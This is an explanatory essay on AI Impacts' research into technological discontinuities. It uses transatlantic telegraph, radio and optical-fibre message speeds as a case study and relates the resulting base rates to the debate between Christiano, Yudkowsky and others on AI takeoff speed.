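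Crossing the ocean was especially hard for the electric telegraph. On land, relays along the line could renew a weakening signal, but nobody had a practical way to power them on the seabed. The early Atlantic cables therefore had to carry the signal the whole way without relays, and transatlantic cables had no repeaters until TAT-1 in 1956. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had predicted that electrical effects in such a long cable would make transmission very slow. He wanted a thicker cable, but the company chose the cheaper one.

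The series records what a system could do, which may differ greatly from what people actually had. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, official messages between Washington and Moscow typically took six hours to arrive, almost a century after a cable could carry a short text across the Atlantic in a few minutes. The two governments then set up a direct hotline, which at first ran partly through TAT-1. It made these important messages much faster using existing technology.

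### Was radio another jump?

AI Impacts also states that radio was probably not a discontinuity in message speed, but gives no data for the claim. The claim is physically plausible because electric signals in a good cable already travel at around 80 per cent of the speed of light, and most of a telegram's transmission time went into sending its characters one after another. Radio could produce a large jump only if operators could send text much faster by radio than by cable.

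Wireless telegraph services across the Atlantic began in the first decade of the twentieth century, and a radio telephone service followed in 1927. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute could read out a 25-word message in 10 seconds. The best telegraph cables eventually reached about 120 words a minute, or 12.5 seconds for the same message. The telephone was only slightly faster than such a cable, but it would have been nearly twenty times as fast as one still working at the eight words a minute of 1866. How much radio sped up messages therefore depends on how quickly cables improved before each radio service opened, and on how fast the early wireless operators could send.

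AI Impacts found no discontinuity between 1866 and the end of its message data in 1928, a period that includes these services. This gives the claim some support, but the study's historical summary mentions only ships and cables, so it is unclear whether the researchers considered radio. Their verdict on radio is a reasonable guess, but checking it would require the sending speeds of the first wireless services and the competing cables.

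Even if the guess is right, it applies only to places a cable could reach. Before radio, a message from New York to a ship in the middle of the Atlantic generally had to wait until the ship reached port. Measured by the time needed to reach a ship at sea, radio would very likely have been an enormous jump, for the same reason the telegraph was one in 1858.

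## What the case contributes to arguments about AI takeoff

The telecommunications study contributes to the debate about AI takeoff mostly as one case in a tally of technologies. If large jumps are rare across technologies, someone with no specific knowledge of AI should think a large jump in AI is unlikely too. Anyone who expects one needs a reason to think AI differs from technologies such as ships, explosives and cables.

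### Reasons to treat AI as special

AI Impacts made this argument in its earlier page on artificial general intelligence. The researchers went through the reasons people had offered for expecting a jump and answered each one. They found no convincing case for putting the chance of a jump "above the extremely low base rate for all technologies", though they considered the question open.

The best-known argument for a fast takeoff is that an AI that can do AI research would speed up its own improvement, with each gain bringing the next one sooner. The researchers replied that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough, for long enough, to dominate the world. They wanted a strong reason or a quantitative model to expect this loop to be an exception.

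Inventors have found many simple things, yet jumps in performance have stayed rare. This counts against the suspicion that intelligence rests on one simple idea and that whoever finds it will gain most of the ability at once. Another worry is that a developer who has built one advanced system can quickly run thousands of copies. The researchers think copying can amplify a jump but can't start one. They pointed out that an audio player can be copied just as easily, and a new one causes no upheaval because it replaces a slightly worse one that is already on everybody's computer.

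Several of these replies depend on the base rate. Their logic is that if the reason for expecting a jump were sound, past technologies would have had jumps in performance more often than they did. But the history of cables is little help in judging the feedback argument, because cables played no part in designing later cables.

### A growing count

The researchers had verified about five discontinuities when they wrote that page. By April 2020, AI Impacts had counted 88 from 63 events. One event can break several trends, as the Pyramid of Djoser did with three different records for structure height.

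| Kind of discontinuity | Trends with at least one (of 38) | Discontinuities | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 20 | 88 | 63 |
| 100 years or more | 15 | 39 | 29 |
| Robust, ten years or more | 16 | 20 | 15 |
| Robust, 100 years or more | 12 | 14 | 10 |

Grace concluded that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". She had earlier taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed. The researchers later received better suggestions and found jumps where they weren't looking for them. The more systematic method also picked up many departures from trend that nobody would notice by eye, and she was unsure how much those matter.

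The dispute about AI takeoff is about whether performance will jump around human-level ability. Grace calculated that large robust jumps supplied about 14 per cent of all the progress in an average trend, and she treats this as the chance that any given level of performance arrives in such a jump. That is much closer to the question about AI than the share of trends that ever jumped, which was 12 out of 38, or 32 per cent. That share is the wrong number to use here because it counts a jump at any time in a trend's recorded history.

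### How much telecommunications moves the count

Grace lists both the bandwidth-distance product and total transatlantic bandwidth among the trends with no robust discontinuity, and writes only that the first "was just pretty smooth". If the researchers had kept to a plain exponential and counted fibre's 27-year jump, the number of trends with a discontinuity would have risen from 20 to 21 of 38, or from 53 to 55 per cent. The number with large robust jumps would have stayed at 12, because 27 years is well short of the 100 needed to count as large. Leaving out telecommunications would give 20 of 35 or 36 trends with a discontinuity, depending on whether its three series count as three trends or two.

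The smooth result is also unsurprising, even if jumps are as common as the tally indicates. The average trend had about one large robust jump per thousand years. At that rate, a series running from 1840 to 2015 has roughly a 16 per cent chance of containing one.

This may be why hardly anyone cites the case by itself. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, refers to Grace's examples as a group, and other contributors mostly quote the percentages. The telecommunications curve comes up separately only when a critic thinks the double exponential was chosen to make the data look smooth.

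### Trends that somebody expected to jump

The tally is only a loose upper bound, because the researchers chose trends that looked likely to jump. One of them explained in a comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an independent estimate by Nuño Sempere, that the 32 per cent is the share of already promising cases that turned out to contain a large robust jump. The team also studied some trends for only short periods and could have missed jumps outside them, which creates a smaller bias in the other direction.

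Sempere tried to avoid the filter by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors were presumably not thinking about discontinuities. After reading briefly about each one, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He considered the discontinuity big in 12 of the 50, or 24 per cent. He guessed that a third of those would pass the stricter test for large robust jumps, which gave him an estimate of about 10 per cent of technologies.

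He suspected that his interest in the subject made him see too many jumps. Earlier work by AI Impacts provides a small check on this. It had already investigated eight of his 50 technologies, seven of which he had marked as plausibly big discontinuities, and had found large, robust discontinuities in three. If the same proportion of his 12 big cases held up, three in seven, that would be about five of the 50 technologies, or 10 per cent again. Eight cases are very few, but the agreement is some reason to prefer 10 per cent to 32 as a starting estimate for a technology nobody has singled out.

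For AI, Sempere raised the figure to 30 per cent, partly because he thought GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might have been a discontinuity. He admitted he had no principled method for this step. Readers objected that GPT-3 had followed a known relationship between a model's size and its performance, and he then found charts suggesting that it was on trend by the usual measure of prediction error. GPT-3 did have ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the largest model four months earlier, but that looks more like a jump in spending than in technology.

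A commenter on the 2021 discussion *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* used the same list of 50 to argue that the base rate of big jumps is much higher than the 5 per cent mentioned there. Both figures could be right, because a technology may well have a 24 per cent chance of a big jump at some point but only a 5 per cent chance of one at a particular level of ability.

### Where the jumps occurred

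Jumps were spread very unevenly across the 38 trends. AI Impacts sorted the metrics by what they describe. A "feature" is a desirable quality that is not the main point of the activity, such as a ship's size. A "performance proxy" is close to the main point, such as how much cotton one worker can clean in a day.

| Type of metric | Trends | Trends with a discontinuity | Discontinuities per trend |
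|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 | 4.6 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Product performance proxy | 6 | 2 | 0.3 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 0.6 |

Jumps are plausibly more common in single features than in overall performance because engineers can push one feature a long way by neglecting everything else. The Paris Gun of the First World War sent shells 25 miles up, but it carried a small payload, wore out its barrels and was too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city. Telecommunications shows a similar contrast. The bandwidth-distance product, which combines two things engineers wanted, grew smoothly, while the speed of a short message across the Atlantic jumped with the first telegraph cable, even though that cable was useless for long texts. By this reasoning, a jump on a single AI benchmark should be less surprising than a jump in general usefulness. But six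 performance proxies are weak evidence for a general rule, and jumps in single features are also easier to find because features are easier to measure.

Grace also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of growth, and that in 14 of those the change came with a discontinuity. If this holds generally, a discontinuity is a warning of more fast progress to come. She called this a quick observation that needs checking. Part of the pattern comes from the measuring rule, which tends to count the first points after a sharp bend as ahead of trend. Fibre would have been another example if the researchers had used a plain exponential.

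### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects AI to transform the economy without a sudden break. The world economy now doubles about every 25 years. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he thinks it will double within four years before it ever doubles within one. He reasons that whoever can build something impressive could probably have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier, and that version would already have mattered.

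People who share this view expect smooth progress especially where many competitors are already trying to improve a metric, because those competitors will have taken the easy gains. By contrast, few people were working on powered flight when the Wright brothers succeeded. Fibre fits the view rather well, since it performed about as well as the best copper cable when it entered service.

In a transcript they published with Cotra, Christiano told Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, that Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been. AlphaGo is the Google DeepMind program that beat a leading human Go player in 2016. Christiano asked him to picture a graph of the quality of chess programs over time and say whether the arrival of neural networks would stand out. In AI Impacts' chess data, which runs from 1984 to 2018, no program was ten years ahead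 of the trend, and the most striking lead was four years, in 2008.

Yudkowsky doubts that such curves are a guide to what comes next. He argued in 2008 that it would be odd for computers to keep improving at the same exponential rate once they were doing the research themselves. Christiano writes that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large impact to come later, counting from today. It comes "sooner" only relative to the arrival of superintelligence.

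*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, a short account of the views of Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, states the disagreement in a form that can be tested against the fibre case. The disagreement is over whether early AGI will improve mainly because existing systems move up their curves or because new systems appear on much steeper ones. Grace replied that she cares whether one system does much better than the one before it.

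Both sides of the takeoff debate can cite optical fibre. Christiano's side can point out that fibre was not much better than the previous system when it arrived, and that anyone watching had time to see it coming. Yudkowsky's side can point to the much faster growth that followed. The bandwidth-distance product had been growing by 11 per cent a year, and after 1977 it roughly doubled annually. A technology growing at the new rate is ten times ahead of the old trend within four years. After ten years it has grown a thousandfold, compared with less than threefold at the old rate.

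A takeoff can be continuous in the same way and still be too fast for anyone to respond to. A company a few months ahead of its rivals has a modest lead if AI doubles in ability every few years, and perhaps a decisive one if it doubles every few weeks. The lack of a discontinuity isn't evidence for either rate of progress.

One reader of *A prior for technological discontinuities* called the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress almost useless for AI risk. He argued that a historian who does enough archival work can make nearly any development look continuous, and he preferred to ask whether it was sudden for the people who had to react to it. Sempere replied that he had not smoothed his cases in that way. He counted radar as a discontinuity because it progressed so fast during the Second World War, even though it went through many versions, each a bit better than the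 last. He also noted that German submarines became much less effective once the Allies deployed it. The reader's question is still more useful for somebody deciding how much time there will be to prepare.

### Measuring AI by the same rule

The ten-year threshold is nearly impossible to reach in AI. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and found that the length of task AI models can complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ten years at that pace is about 17 doublings, or a factor of about 145,000. If the best model could manage one-hour tasks, the next would have to manage tasks that take a person some 70 working years to meet the threshold. Their data suggest that growth may have sped up in 2024, which would be a change of slope like the one in telecommunications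 around 1977.

Spending gives an equally strange result. In the discussion of Sempere's estimate, one participant imagined a secret American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, costing about $1 trillion at a time when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. He calculated that this ten-thousandfold leap would be slightly less than four years ahead of trend, because computing for AI had been growing so quickly, so AI Impacts would not record it as even a moderate discontinuity.

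### Steady progress and sudden records

Even if AI's abilities improve smoothly, AI could suddenly break a record in another field. Grace used the first intercontinental missile, tested in 1957, to explain how this can happen. A ballistic missile must travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Rockets could therefore improve gradually for years without affecting the record for delivering a weapon across the ocean, then break it by an enormous margin as soon as they had the range. She thought someone watching the rockets, and not just the record, could have predicted the jump. Similarly, a steadily improving AI system may go from just failing at an important problem to just solving it, which would make the record in that field jump.

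AI Impacts said it would expect more jumps around AGI if recent AI progress had included a substantial discontinuity on a metric that people had already worked to improve. It discussed one possible example, AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and shogi. The researchers had heard that AlphaZero was far ahead of earlier programs at playing several games with one system. They had not checked this, and they did not know whether anyone had put much effort into that ability before. Even if the claim was right, they doubted that a single jump amid smooth progress in many other areas should raise expectations of further jumps very much.
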